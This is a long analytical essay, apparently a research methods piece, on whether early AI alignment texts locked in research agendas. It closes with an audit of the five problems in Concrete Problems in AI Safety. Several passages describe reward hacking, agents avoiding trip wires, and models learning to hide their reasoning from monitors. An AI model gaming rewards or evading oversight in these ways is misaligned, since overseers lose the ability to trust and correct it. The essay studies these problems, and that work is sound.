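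**Communities with little contact.** AI ethics is an imperfect comparison because it is less separate from AI safety than collaboration rates suggest. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations in their network stayed within either safety or ethics. But they also classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as mixed, meaning that those authors' papers used both safety and ethics terms. Ideas can also spread between the two communities through a small number of papers, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them.

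Ethics researchers who argue that attention to existential risk draws money and talent away from present harms cannot show what researchers would have done without the early framing, because they must know that framing to reject it. Machine-learning researchers who worked on robustness before 2016 would probably make a better comparison, since the most cited works in that area came from outside the alignment community.

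**Independent rediscovery.** The safety and ethics communities share some problems. Roytburg and Miller pair interpretability in safety with transparency in ethics, because both respond to models that nobody can see into, and scalable oversight with accountability, because both concern the human supervision of complex systems. If ethics researchers reached these problems through law and work on fairness, their discovery did not depend on Bostrom. Without him, though, researchers might not have framed the problems as he did, since asking who is liable for a system's decisions is different from asking how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors.

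To test this more systematically, an investigator could write neutral descriptions of ten problems in a founding text and look for each problem in papers by authors with no traceable contact with that text. Suppose these outside authors raised six of the ten. If five of those six are still active in alignment research, but only one of the other four is, the problems that lasted are mostly ones that people find without the text. If all of the other four are still active too, but only among people who know the text, those four are good candidates for a founder effect. Ten problems would be too few to settle the question, and the investigator should also ask the outside authors where they got their ideas.

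**Language models.** Researchers developed the early framings without anticipating that the most capable AI systems would learn mainly by predicting text. If agendas last because they are useful, those that suit language models should have done well regardless of age. If an early start protects agendas, old ones that suit the models badly should have held on better than newer ones that suit them equally badly. The invented figures below show each group's output after ChatGPT's release as a percentage of its output before.

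| Agendas | Suit language models well | Suit language models badly |
|---|---|---|
| Began before 2017 | 90% | 60% |
| Began in 2017–2021 | 85% | 20% |

The evidence for a founder effect is the 40-point gap in the right-hand column. Raters should judge how well an agenda suits language models from descriptions written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, without seeing the agenda's later output. The comparison would still favor old agendas, because the weakest of them had died out before it began. Matching old and new agendas on size and recent growth would reduce this bias. The investigator should also leave out RLHF, because it helped cause the change that the test treats as an outside event. Silva's conference counts cover the years on either side of ChatGPT's release, but a fair test of the oldest agendas would also need to cover the Alignment Forum.

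A training programme could randomly assign half its newcomers to read *Superintelligence* first and the other half to read *Concrete Problems* first, then compare their agendas three years later. The trial would need about 290 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 30% of one half and 20% of the other chose a given agenda, so several programmes would have to take part. It could show that a first text influences which agenda individuals choose, but not how the field would have developed if one of the texts had never been written.

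### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Studying what happens after an agenda loses its leader is the design with the best precedent. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. Few of these deaths can have been related to the state of the scientists' fields, so they are close to chance events.

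For each paper that a star scientist had led in the last five years of life, Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm to find related articles. The algorithm compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, and ignores citations and co-authorship. They treated each set of articles as a small subfield, and matched these 3,076 subfields to 31,142 others whose stars were still alive. They matched on the original paper's journal, year, number of authors and citations, and on the star's age.

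The analysis is a difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the subfields that lost a star with the change in those that did not. In simplified form, the expected number of papers in subfield i in year t is

exp(β₁ × After + β₂ × After × Lost + age effects + δₜ + γᵢ).

"After" is 1 in the years following the death, or following the corresponding date for a matched subfield, and "Lost" is 1 for subfields whose star died. δₜ and γᵢ account for differences between calendar years and between subfields, so β₂ measures the effect of the loss.

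Papers by the stars' former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, which was not clearly different from zero. The growth among non-collaborators came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. It was largest among the most influential papers, with the number that reached the top 1% for citations rising by about 38%.

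The newcomers worked on questions close to the dead scientist's own but drew on other sources. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited earlier work in it did not increase. In the terms used for alignment, the problem persisted while the lineage weakened, so a topic model would have shown continuity where citation tracing would have shown a break.

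Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such an eminent figure. The stars had not kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a National Institutes of Health grant panel and another three had edited journals. The increase was larger where the star had been more eminent, and it seemed to be smaller where close collaborators sat on grant panels, but these comparisons between subfields show only correlations.

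This is strong evidence that particular people can keep a research area from changing direction. It is weaker evidence that starting early matters, because a star may have led a subfield by being better rather than earlier. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their results to other kinds of science. They expect insiders to succeed a leader in fields that need expensive shared equipment, and they expect fields where people work alone or in very small groups to change more easily. They leave industrial research as an open question. Alignment includes both theorists who work alone and company teams that need huge amounts of computing power, so it could show both patterns.

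The small number of events is a more serious obstacle. The standard error on the outsiders' increase was about three percentage points with 452 deaths. It would be about 12 times as large with only three such events, so output would have to roughly double or halve for the change to be distinguishable from chance. Azoulay and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could at least check whether the effect also appears in the smallest and youngest subfields.

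### What happens when a field grows

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for a different sign of lock-in, a list of most-cited papers that stops changing. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they took the 50 most-cited papers and correlated their ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change, and 0 means one year's order does not help predict the next year's.

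The predicted correlation was 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the top papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1%, the typical paper took nine years to get there in a small subject and less than one year in a very large one.

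Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to absorb may judge new work by its relation to famous papers, so authors cite those papers to show where their own work belongs. New ideas may also compete so intensely that none gets enough attention to spread. The first mechanism, like the copying of references, could keep *Superintelligence* well cited even if researchers no longer use it.

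Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. One especially relevant alternative is that a young field may try several directions until it finds a productive set of ideas, which then make the field grow. In that case, the early canon is stable because it was good. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* tests part of this explanation by comparing each subject with itself over time and adjusting for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing, compared with the roughly 0.25 implied by the unadjusted figures. Size therefore still seems to matter, but much less than the headline result suggests.

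The supplement also reports a test of whether researchers keep the habits of the period in which they entered. In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject, how often authors cited the top papers depended 16 to 30 times as much on the field's current size as on its size when they started, so veterans had largely adapted. This counts against one kind of cohort effect, but the analysis did not cover which texts people had read first.

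The study gives little support to the idea that alignment's earliest texts are permanently canonical. Silva counted about 1,282 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025. The canon still changes in subjects of that size, and alignment was far smaller when Omohundro and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. If the pattern holds, the hardest texts to displace will be those that are prominent when the field becomes large, whether or not they came first. Alignment researchers also read the much larger literature on AI in general, where the canon may already be settled, but that canon would consist mostly of machine-learning papers rather than early alignment texts.

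An investigator could check directly whether alignment's top 50 is more stable than is normal for a subject of its size. Chu and Evans have released their figures for each subject and year, including the number of papers and the rank correlation. The investigator would also need a yearly citation count for every work that alignment papers cite.

### Three shocks in alignment

An event is useful as a test if its cause was unrelated to the merits of the research and it affected some agendas much more than others. The three most obvious candidates each fall short in a different way.

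The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed with it in November 2022. The exchange failed for reasons unrelated to alignment, which makes the fund's collapse the closest thing the field has had to a chance event. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so a simple comparison of the field before and after would mix the effects of the two events.

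A better comparison would be between projects that had received their grants and projects that had been approved but not yet paid. Suppose there were 20 of each, and that two years later 16 of the paid projects and 11 of the unpaid ones were still active. The difference is 25 percentage points, but with so few projects the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 53. Some recipients also faced the prospect of having to return their grants, and other donors may have funded some of the unpaid projects, so the two groups would differ less in funding than this comparison assumes.

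That comparison would show only whether agendas depend on funding. To test the effect of an early start, the investigator would have to divide the 40 projects again, by age, and check whether older agendas lasted longer than newer ones after a similar loss of funding. This test would require the fund's grant records, payment dates and a history of each project's other funding.

**MIRI's turn to governance** is the most relevant event, because it removed the main sponsor of one of the six founding texts. But MIRI largely gave up technical research, around the start of 2024, because its leaders no longer expected that research to succeed in time. If agent foundations had then declined, the same doubts could have explained both the decline and MIRI's decision.

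Work on agent foundations continued outside MIRI, so the agenda did not depend entirely on MIRI. An investigator could count papers by MIRI's former co-authors separately from papers by everyone else, as Azoulay and colleagues did in the life sciences. If the same pattern held, former co-authors would publish less, while everyone else would publish more and cite MIRI less. However, the counts from before the change will be unreliable because MIRI kept much of its work private.

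OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike said that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities, so the closure didn't happen by chance. He then moved to Anthropic to continue similar work, which undermines any comparison between the two companies because Anthropic gained a researcher whom OpenAI had lost. The team also existed for less than a year, which makes it a poor test of framings from 2014 or earlier. Tracking the later papers and jobs of everyone on the team could help show whether research on supervising stronger models depends on one employer.

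### Whether a better path was available

Suppose one of these tests did show that an early start had kept an agenda alive. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, would ask whether anything had been lost. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but does no harm. Two video formats may be equally good, for example, and chance decides between them.
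- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree:** people knew, or could have known, of a better alternative that they could feasibly have chosen, and they did not choose it.

Only the third degree involves an avoidable error, which Liebowitz and Margolis think is rare. If a better option exists, the people who would gain from it have a reason to organise a switch. If the effort of organising the switch would outweigh the gain, the better option was never available. They were still making this argument in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), which recalls their earlier challenges to the evidence for lock-in.

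Much of what people might regret about early alignment research would be second-degree path dependence. Theorists who studied idealised agents in 2014 could not have known that language models would dominate the field ten years later. Showing third-degree path dependence would require evidence from the time, such as rejected grant applications for an agenda that informed people already thought was better. Liebowitz and Margolis also describe a trap in which most people prefer the alternative but do not realise that others agree. AE Studio's survey, in which researchers judged their colleagues' preferences accurately, is slight evidence against such a trap in alignment.

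The economist Paul David, who made the typewriter keyboard layout the best-known example of lock-in, answered the critics in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999). He objects that part of their argument is circular. They infer that no better option exists because nobody has switched to one, which assumes that people always correct such mistakes. The equivalent in alignment would be to say that a neglected agenda cannot be promising, or someone would have funded it. He also asks why the burden of proof should fall only on those who think the losses are large, when the critics have not shown that the losses are small.

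David thinks that showing two things about a turning point is enough to establish path dependence. The first is that several paths were open, each stable enough that people would not soon have drifted back to a common one. The second is that whatever determined which one was taken had no real connection with the issues that now seem important. Showing that the outcome was inefficient takes a further argument.

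His reply seems right about the causal question, because even first-degree path dependence is path dependence. The objection matters more to a funder deciding whether to move money, who could learn that an agenda survived through early luck and still not know whether another would do better.

David's second condition may be hard to meet in alignment. The early writers openly hoped to recruit people to the problems they thought most important, so the selection was partly deliberate and closely related to what is now at stake. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's book on a similar case, railway track gauges. According to the review, the people involved understood how adoption encourages further adoption and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. The reviewer considered it unresolved how efficient the result was.

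### A test plan written in advance

All these designs leave the investigator with many choices, such as which agendas to compare and how many years to include. An investigator who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a combination that supports the answer they expected. Preregistration limits this by having the investigator publish a dated plan before looking at the data.

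In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) registered a plan to examine at least 30 alignment papers, drawn at random from four areas. Two people will check each paper for five yes-or-no features, such as independent verification of its main claim, and report how often they agree. The study measures research practice rather than how long agendas last, but a persistence study could use the same structure.

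So far, Navaie has reported only a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone. None of the ten had independent verification, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 27.8% for the share of papers that have it. Even the full sample would give wide intervals. If 15 of 30 papers had a feature, the 95% interval would be about 33% to 67%. A study that has to detect a change between two periods would need many more papers.

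A plan for testing founder effects could run as follows:

1. **State the claim and what would count against it.** For example: "After a loss of funding, agendas that began before 2017 keep a larger share of their output than similar agendas that began later. A difference of less than ten percentage points counts against an important founder effect."
2. **Fix the measures.** Name the founding texts, write the narrow and broad definitions of the field, and say whether the outcome is work on the same problem, use of the same method or descent through citations. Azoulay and colleagues' results show that these can move in opposite directions.
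3. **Choose the comparison agendas from earlier data only.** Match them on size, growth over the previous three years, the mix of forum and conference papers, and how well they suit language models.
4. **Set the period.** Three years before the event and three years after would be reasonable. Leave out the first six months, when papers already in progress will still be appearing.
5. **Calculate the precision beforehand.** If the available events could reveal only a doubling or halving of output, say so, and treat the study as descriptive.
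6. **Plan false tests.** Repeat the analysis as if the event had happened two years earlier, and then as if it had affected each comparison agenda in turn. With one affected agenda and 19 comparisons, the strongest possible result is that the affected one changed most, which would happen by chance one time in 20.
7. **Separate the roles.** The people who code the papers should not know which agendas suffered a loss, and the person who proposed the hypothesis should not be the only coder.
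8. **Register the plan, then report every result.** List any departures from it, with the reasons.

Registration is less convincing for the three shocks above, because anyone who knows the field already has a rough idea of what followed them. The same plan could instead apply to future events. It might cover, say, every closure of an alignment team of at least ten people, and every withdrawal by a funder that has provided at least a fifth of an agenda's money. An investigator who registered those rules now could start collecting output and funding data for all the field's agendas before anyone knows which of them will next lose a team or a funder.

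## A worked example: what became of the five problems in a 2016 agenda

Of the six candidate founding texts, the one from 2016 is the easiest to check in detail, because its authors divided their agenda into five named problems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

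- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but the people in the office have no time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
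- **Robustness to distributional shift:** the robot cleans an office with harsh products that worked well on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a system the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when people know what they want but cannot practically check for it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right.

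"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also argues that researchers can discuss accidents usefully without invoking a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal, and that invoking one can lead to imprecise speculation. It proposes experiments for all five problems. An investigator can therefore ask whether people still work on each problem, whether they use the methods proposed in 2016, and whether they still frame the problem without reference to superintelligence.

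### Four readings for each problem

*Concrete Problems* was the second most cited work in Toner and Acharya's cluster on AI risk. That ranking is for the whole paper, and dividing its citations among the five problems would require reading the text around each citation.

A coder might find later works using the 2016 paper in different ways. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) recommends it as a fuller review but organises safety problems by a 2018 scheme of specification, robustness and assurance. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark" and uses its five problems as headings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes its categories and its cleaning robot example, then turns to a 2022 list that adds monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which a system operates.

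The fourth, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), is more critical. It matches three of the problems to real cases. The case for safe exploration is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 vocabulary describes some real failures but that management, users and the people a system affects need more attention.

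A coder should mark this citation as both "builds on" and "disputes", because Raji and Dobbe adopt the 2016 definitions to criticise the framing. The paper's newest references are from 2020, so it probably reflects how critics read the agenda then.

The table adds the other three readings. Its last column matches each problem to the area with the closest description in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, and gives that area's average scores out of five for importance and tractability.

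| Problem | Use in citing papers | Topic data | Agenda lists | Nearest rated area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Raji and Dobbe, 2024: definition adopted, framing disputed | | | O'Brien and colleagues, 2025: robustness to underspecification, 4.17 and 3.67 (6 raters) |
| Reward hacking | *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, 2021: taken as a heading | | Arb Research, 2025: entry covering specification gaming | O'Brien and colleagues, 2025: causal incentives, 2.90 and 2.90 (10 raters) |
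| Scalable oversight | Raji and Dobbe, 2024: definition adopted, framing disputed | | Arb Research, 2025: debate; weaker models supervising stronger ones. Casper and Mindermann, 2026: verifying oversight done by AI | O'Brien and colleagues, 2025: debate, 4.10 and 3.50 (10 raters) |
| Safe exploration | Raji and Dobbe, 2024: definition adopted, framing disputed | *AI Safety for Everyone*, 2025: terms from safe reinforcement learning prominent | Casper and Mindermann, 2026: confining agents so that mistakes stay contained (partial match) | |
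| Distributional shift | *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, 2021: taken as a heading | | Arb Research, 2025: "Goals misgeneralize out of distribution", a concern attached to at least 14 entries | O'Brien and colleagues, 2025: uncertainty quantification, 3.75 and 3.75 (4 raters) |

Six of the 20 cells are blank for lack of evidence, which does not show that work has stopped. Four of these are in the topic column. Roytburg and Miller used "reward hacking", "scalable oversight" and "distributional shift" as search terms, but a search term does not measure the size of a topic. Silva's robustness figures, quoted earlier, also cover defence, capability control and threat modelling, so they do not measure distributional shift alone.

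### Where the readings disagree

Scalable oversight has the strongest set of readings, but the name now covers a harder problem. In 2016 the difficulty was that people had too little time. A user could judge the robot's work by examining the office for a few hours, but nobody could do that for every training example. The main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time. A first experiment would reveal the reward in a random 10% of attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, and test whether the agent learned almost as fast as it would if it saw the reward every time.

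In much of the 2025 work that Arb Research lists, the supervisor is less capable than the system, so extra time would not be enough. Casper and Mindermann add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand the system of oversight itself. Arb Research links the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones with the concern that a superintelligence could hack its software supervisors, though the researchers who do this work may not make the same link. Still, the problem now looks closer to the one in Bostrom's 2014 book than to the one in the 2016 agenda, although it has kept the agenda's name for it.

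One method from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did last. The paper suggested training a model to predict the reward, then using its predictions wherever the real reward was unavailable. Christiano and Amodei used a model of this kind in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), and the method developed into RLHF.

The rating for oversight depends heavily on which area counts as nearest. Debate ranks 32nd of the 76 areas that O'Brien and colleagues scored. A coder who chose "oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents" instead would record scores of 4.67 and 4.22 and a rank of fourth. Debate is the closer match because it is a way to extend limited human judgement, whereas the other area covers building tools to track what agents do.

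Side effects are harder to trace because the broken-vase example has moved to a different problem. In 2016, the broken vase was a side effect of a badly written objective. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, a robot vacuum breaks a vase because nothing in its training taught it that vases are fragile, and the example comes under robustness. A coder who relied on headings would record a decline in work on side effects and growth in work on robustness. Arb Research defines AI safety as a whole as technical work to prevent "large unintended negative effects on the world", which is too broad to show that anyone is still working on the 2016 problem.

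The best evidence that someone is comes from the survey's description of robustness to underspecification, the problem of keeping agents aligned when their objectives are vague. One of its two example papers, from 2020, is by Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. They penalise an agent when its actions change how well it could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing.

Amodei and colleagues had proposed a similar comparison. They first considered a penalty d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state. A robot with this penalty would try to prevent all change, including changes made by other people. They therefore suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. This had a problem too, they noted, since a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely just stop. So both the problem and a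 version of the method persisted until at least 2020. The 2025 scores are less informative, because only six people rated the area and it was among the ten areas with the most disagreement.

The topic data and the survey differ on safe exploration. Safe reinforcement learning is prominent in the literature that *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed, but O'Brien and colleagues dropped "safe reinforcement learning for non-LLM systems" and the other three areas in its category for lack of ratings. They had set out to invite researchers who wrote the example papers for every area, so the missing ratings reflect who replied and which areas those people chose to rate.

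The 2026 interest in confining agents resembles a method from 2016 called bounded exploration, which lets a system experiment freely wherever its worst mistake would be recoverable, such as when a drone is flying high above the ground. But the 2016 problem was about mistakes made in order to learn, while an agent in a sandbox may simply be doing its job. The Uber case doesn't clearly fit the 2016 problem either. The company was collecting data for its algorithms, but the car hit the pedestrian because it failed to recognise someone crossing outside a crosswalk, not because it was trying out a risky action. That failure fits distributional shift at least as well.

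Distributional shift has divided into several lines of work. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that performed well on unfamiliar inputs and recognised when it was performing badly. One method they discussed weights each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how common that input was in training and p*(x) is how common it is in use. If noisy recordings make up 10% of a speech system's training data but 40% of what it processes in use, each noisy example gets a weight of four and each clean one a weight of about two thirds. The method assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, and they warned that nobody can test this without labelled data from the new setting.

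Work on uncertainty quantification still aims to recognise bad performance, mostly with other statistical tools. Goal misgeneralisation, a label Arb Research gives to many entries, is a different failure, in which a model remains competent in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Counting every entry with that label as a continuation of the 2016 problem would overstate how much that problem has persisted.

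### Reward hacking in 2016 and in 2025

The 2016 paper and the 2025 review by Arb Research describe the same basic problem, in which a system satisfies its formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The review calls it "specification gaming" in an entry on reinforcement learning and "reward hacking" in an entry on monitoring models' written reasoning. Searching for only one of these names would miss part of the work.

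Some of the proposed remedies are also similar. Amodei and colleagues suggested capping the reward so that extreme strategies would earn no extra reward. The 2025 entry on mild optimisation describes the related idea of settling for a good enough result. An objection from 2016 still applies to both, since a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can reach even a modest target by closing its eyes.

Another remedy has moved from safe exploration to specification gaming. The 2016 section on safe exploration discussed optimising for the worst case instead of the average. The 2025 entry on specification gaming lists two methods that also guard against bad cases, pessimistic reinforcement learning and minimax regret, as ways to keep agents safe when the objective is wrong.

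Both documents consider detection as well as prevention. The 2016 paper proposed trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that would set off an alarm if used. It warned that a capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do harm less visibly. In 2025 researchers could read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, which was not possible with the agents of 2016. Arb Research gives a similar warning about this method, that training may teach the model to obscure its reasoning.

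The expected consequences of reward hacking have changed more. In 2016, the concern was that an agent that had found an easy source of reward would keep using it. The 2025 entry on inoculation prompting addresses a wider danger, that mild misbehaviour in training will spread to other behaviour.

These similarities show that the problem and several approaches to it persisted, but they do not show that the 2025 researchers took them from the 2016 paper. Economists described Goodhart's law (that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target) long before 2016, and the paper credits them. An investigator could test for the paper's influence by recording whether and how each reward hacking paper listed by Arb Research cites *Concrete Problems*.

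### The text, its authors or the problems themselves

None of the five problems began with the 2016 paper, as its references show. It cites a 1988 survey of methods for detecting changes in signals. Safe exploration was "arguably the most studied" of the five, and thorough reviews of it were already in print. Daniel Dewey had written in 2011 about agents that might tamper with their own rewards, and Stuart Armstrong had discussed reducing an agent's impact in 2012. The section on oversight draws heavily on an essay from Christiano's blog. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that side effects and reward hacking had received less attention than the problems of the learning process, so the paper could make more difference there.

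The authors' careers are a second possible explanation. Amodei and Olah later founded Anthropic (Synthesis AI blog). The authors' influence is clearest in scalable oversight. For both debate and amplification (using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones), O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2018 paper co-written by Christiano and Amodei. The 2016 paper proposed neither method. Two of its authors therefore kept working on the problem but replaced most of the paper's suggestions, as one would expect if the agenda lasted because of its authors.

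This explanation works less well for the agenda as a whole. In 2025 Arb Research listed Olah under reverse engineering, the study of how a model computes its answers. The 2016 paper called such work "transparency" and treated it as a related topic outside its five problems. Arb listed Christiano and Steinhardt together under work on revealing information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. This work is close to oversight because it aims partly to supervise models on tasks too difficult for people to check.

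Amodei and colleagues also listed six related topics: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. These offer a comparison group, because if a place among the five problems gave a topic a lasting advantage, the five should have grown faster than the six. Two of the six have done very well without it. Interpretability, a form of transparency, made up about a third of Silva's safety papers in 2025, and Casper and Mindermann put preventing misuse first among their updated priorities. However, these two examples are chosen with hindsight. A fair test would measure the growth of all 11 topics since 2016 and compare each with its growth before the paper appeared.

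Three further kinds of evidence would help to separate the text from the people and the problems:

- **Earlier trends.** If papers on safe exploration were increasing by 20% a year before June 2016 and by 20% afterwards, the text probably made little difference to that problem. A clear acceleration in reward hacking, but not in similar topics that the paper left out, would favour the text.
- **Work by outsiders.** Suppose 300 papers in 2025 address scalable oversight, and 120 of them come from the six authors, their co-authors or Anthropic. If 27 of the other 180 build on the 2016 paper, its direct and acknowledged influence outside that circle is 15%. Uncited influence could make the true figure higher.
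- **Budgets.** Grant and staffing records would show whether a problem grew after money arrived or had already grown without it. They would not be fully independent of the text, because funders read it too. The authors thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for helpful discussions.

Google could provide a partial test of whether the work depended on particular people. Three of the six authors worked there in 2016, and Amodei and Olah later left. If Google's output on the five problems changed no more after they left than its output on similar topics, the work there did not depend on them. The comparison would be weakest for oversight, because Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the debate paper with Christiano and Amodei, later joined DeepMind.

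### Audit opinion

This section examines whether each problem was still an active subject of research in 2025–26 and, separately, whether the 2016 text is the reason. Each opinion below covers both claims and uses an auditor's terms. An opinion is clean if the evidence supports a claim, qualified if the evidence supports it with exceptions, and a disclaimer if there is too little evidence to judge.

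- **Negative side effects: qualified opinion, low confidence.** Experts rated a related area as important, and one of its example papers continues a 2016 method, but that paper dates from 2020. No topic data or clear agenda entry supports the statement. The evidence on cause is insufficient.
- **Reward hacking: clean opinion, high confidence.** The problem is present under two names, and several remedies resemble those of 2016. The low scores for causal incentives carry little weight, because that area is a poor match. The text may have helped to spread the problem, but no citation evidence establishes this.
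- **Scalable oversight: qualified opinion, high confidence.** Work under this name is active and well supported. The exception is that much of it addresses supervisors who are less capable than the system, while the 2016 problem was mainly a shortage of their time. Continued work by the authors explains its survival better than the text alone does, with moderate confidence.
- **Safe exploration: disclaimer of opinion.** The topic evidence is favourable but general, the survey produced no usable rating, and the agenda entry matches only in part. A survey of reinforcement-learning and robotics researchers would be the most useful next step. The text is unlikely to be the main cause of any survival, because a substantial literature already existed.
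- **Robustness to distributional shift: qualified opinion, moderate confidence.** Research continues on models that recognise their own uncertainty. Work on goal misgeneralisation should be counted separately, and the rating rests on four people. The problem's long history outside alignment makes the 2016 text an unlikely main cause, also with moderate confidence.
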